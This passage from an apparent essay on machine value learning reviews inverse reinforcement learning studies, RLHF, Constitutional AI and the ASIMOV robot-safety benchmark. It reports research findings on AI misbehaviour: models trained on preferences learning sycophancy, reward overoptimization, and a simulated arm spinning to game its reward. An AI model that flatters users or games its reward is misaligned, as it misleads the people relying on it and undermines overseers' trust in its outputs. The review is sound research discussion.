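In the smaller test, a robot had to rescue six lost people and fight a fire. After 25 comparisons, the robot trained with MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 time steps on the fire. After 1,000 comparisons, a method that learned from comparisons alone saved nearly as many people, 5.62, but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. MORAL had also been given 50 demonstrations of rescuing and a hand-written reward for firefighting. The result shows that demonstrations can greatly reduce the number of comparisons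 a judge has to make, but the judge still had to decide how to rank saving people against fighting the fire.

Peschl and colleagues also found that performance dropped when they trained new policies on the rewards from adversarial IRL. They took this as a sign that the rewards were tied to the situations the original policy had visited. Robotics researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to reuse such rewards.

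### Learning how much a value counts

The rewards in MORAL are unnamed neural networks, so one cannot tell from a high score whether the robot was kind or just tidy. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) want machines to represent values explicitly. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they start with a list of named values and split the learning into two parts.

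1. From comparisons between runs, learn how well each action serves each value.
2. From an agent's behaviour, use maximum entropy IRL to learn how much weight the agent gives to each value.

The first test simulates a fire in a high-rise building and scores a firefighter's actions on two values. "Professionalism" means following good firefighting practice, such as having the right equipment before containing a fire. "Proximity" means saving as many lives as possible, even in dangerous conditions. Evacuating people from a fierce fire scores well on proximity but may score badly on professionalism, because it risks the firefighter's life.

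The researchers wrote rules that score every action in each of 1,200 situations on both values, professionalism and proximity. A computer used these scores to work out which run in each of 10,000 pairs was better and by how much, and a neural network learned to reproduce the scores. IRL then inferred the weights that six simulated firefighters gave to the two values. For a firefighter with true weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it inferred 0.201 and 0.800. The inferred value systems ranked more than 99 per cent of new pairs of runs correctly.

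The second test used a road network based on part of Shanghai, with 714 stretches of road. The values were sustainability (measured by fuel use), comfort, and efficiency (measured by travel time). IRL reproduced every simulated driver's choice of routes, apart from ties, but it often got the weights wrong. The table gives the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Inferred weights | New pairs ranked correctly |
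|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads that save time usually save fuel too, so different weights can produce the same routes. The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability at all, but his inferred weights show a slight concern for it.

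This mistake is harmless until saving time and saving fuel come apart. Suppose a new road opens that is slow but uses little fuel, with a time cost of 6 and a fuel cost of 1. The old road has a time cost of 4 and a fuel cost of 9, and the two are equally comfortable. Leaving out comfort, the driver's true costs are

new road = 0.67 × 6 = 4.02

old road = 0.67 × 4 = 2.68

so he takes the old road. With the inferred weights, they are

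new road = 0.148 × 1 + 0.447 × 6 ≈ 2.83

old road = 0.148 × 9 + 0.447 × 4 ≈ 3.12

and a machine acting for him would take the new one.

Conditions were otherwise nearly ideal for IRL. The algorithm received the exact frequencies of each agent's choices instead of a sample of trips. The agents pursued only the named values, and all of them meant the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may not share such meanings, and that they have not yet tested the method on real records of people making a series of decisions.

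The definition of professionalism came from the comparisons, not from IRL. In real use, experts would have to make those comparisons. The researchers expect such data to be scarce and recordings of behaviour to be relatively easy to collect. If they are right, IRL could be useful for estimating how much different people care about values that somebody else has already defined.

### Sharing onions

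*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes machines learning from the behaviour of real people. The researchers argue that cultures differ too much for a universal moral code, so a machine should pick up the values of the community it works in, as a child does.

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver onion soups, earning 10 points for each. A second cook, controlled by the computer, had to walk much farther to fetch onions. Players could give up some of their soup-making time to leave onions for this cook on a counter between the two kitchens, which the researchers counted as altruism.

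In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants 0.14. The researchers cut the recordings into 2,958 short runs, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it down. In 476 of them, the onion went to the other cook. The researchers then used neural-network maximum entropy IRL to learn one reward from each group, one from a program that always shared, and one from a program that never did.

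The researchers compared the rewards by dividing the average reward for sharing an onion by the average reward for cooking it. The ratio was higher for the reward learned from Latino participants, and both groups' ratios fell between those of the two programs. The order stayed the same in six new kitchens, where the researchers had changed how much effort it took to help. This is some evidence that the rewards captured a general tendency to share and not just a route across one kitchen. But the ratio doesn't measure how often a machine helped, and nobody outside the study judged whether the machines behaved well.

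The new kitchens also belonged to the same game and used the same 18 input numbers, which the researchers had chosen by hand. These included whether there was an onion on the shared counter and whether the other cook was holding one. The 2025 journal version, *Culturally-attuned AI*, adds a different task that requires altruistic choices, which is a harder test of whether the learned values carry over.

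It is less clear that the machines learned a culture's values. The two groups overlapped heavily, and gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Men shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues report that this effect was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. The researchers chose which groups to treat as cultures, so the same method could have produced a "male" and a "female" value system if they had divided participants by gender.

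Another result suggests that participants returned favours, which is a norm in many societies but one that the learned rewards could not express. In the second round, participants had the longer walk, and half of them got help from the computer-controlled cook. Those who got help shared significantly more in the third round, while the others shared about as much as before. None of the 18 inputs recorded whether the other cook had helped earlier, and the researchers trained the rewards only on the first round, before anyone had a favour to return.

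The data also measure how much people shared, not how much they thought they should share. Someone who kept every onion may have believed sharing was right but wanted the points, or may not have noticed the other cook's calls for help.

### Learning from judgements and written principles

Researchers can instead ask people to judge an action, or use what people have written. Oliveira and colleagues contrast their approach with Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements of described situations. According to Wu and Lin, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed in 2016 that machines learn values from stories, which reflect the culture that produced them. Wu and Lin doubted that stories contain enough detail for a task like driving. But text and judgements have become the main sources of norms for machines that have to respond to almost any request.

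A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its training data include many descriptions of behaviour that people praise or condemn. Predicting text does not by itself make a model helpful or decent, so developers train it further. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the standard method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors rank several answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, using the same exponential formula as the drone that learned from comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

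People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The learned reward covered many kinds of requests, a far broader range than anything robots have learned from demonstrations. But it was learned from the judgments of about 40 contractors, who followed the company's written instructions and agreed with one another on only about three in four comparisons.

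*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of these human judgements with written principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, such as avoiding harm, and learns from the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and these comparisons train the reward model. The researchers still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness. People can read and dispute the principles, but they are short, and the model's interpretation of them comes from its earlier training.

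Rewards learned from judgements can fail in much the same way as the robots' did. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one, and that reward models trained on their choices sometimes score it higher. A model trained on such preferences can learn to flatter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that optimising a model too hard for a learned reward eventually makes its answers worse, as measured by a separate, larger reward model standing in for human judgement. The simulated arm that earned a high reward by spinning had the same problem.

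One of Knoks and Slavkovik's two further criticisms of training on human feedback is that the moral behaviour it produces cannot be reproduced in new environments. This seems too strong as a general claim, because language models respond sensibly to many requests for which no contractor ranked answers. It is still hard to predict on which requests they will fail.

The other criticism is that having maximised a reward is not a real justification, which echoes Arnold and colleagues' demand for machines that can give reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik add that someone who cooks a vegan lunch can satisfy us by saying that it seemed right, but we would be slower to trust the same answer from a machine. Language models can produce long and reasonable explanations, but an explanation can be convincing without describing how the model reached its answer.

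### Testing robots against written rules

Language models that also process images now help to control robots, so how well they recognise norms has physical consequences. In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test this ability. They used real scenes and hospital reports of injuries to generate situations in which an action would be undesirable or dangerous. They then measured how often a model's answers about whether such actions were undesirable agreed with human judgements.

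They also had models write "constitutions", or lists of rules for a robot, based on such situations, and used a further procedure to amend the rules to allow for exceptions. Generated constitutions produced the best result, 84.3 per cent agreement with human judgement, and did better than rules written by people or no constitution at all. The benchmark concentrates on difficult situations, so the remaining disagreement, about one case in six, is not an estimate of how often a household robot would do something dangerous.

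In September 2025, Google DeepMind released an expanded version alongside its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models. It added video, new types of question and more rare situations. The company reported that its model understood safety better when it reasoned before answering.

These tests cover a much wider range of situations than sparing ghosts or sharing onions, and people can inspect the rules. The tests mainly measure whether a model can tell that an action is dangerous. Sermanet and colleagues also showed a robot rejecting actions that its constitution forbade, but a robot at work has to notice danger without a question drawing attention to it. For example, it may correctly answer that a hot pan should not go near a child but fail to see the child behind the counter.
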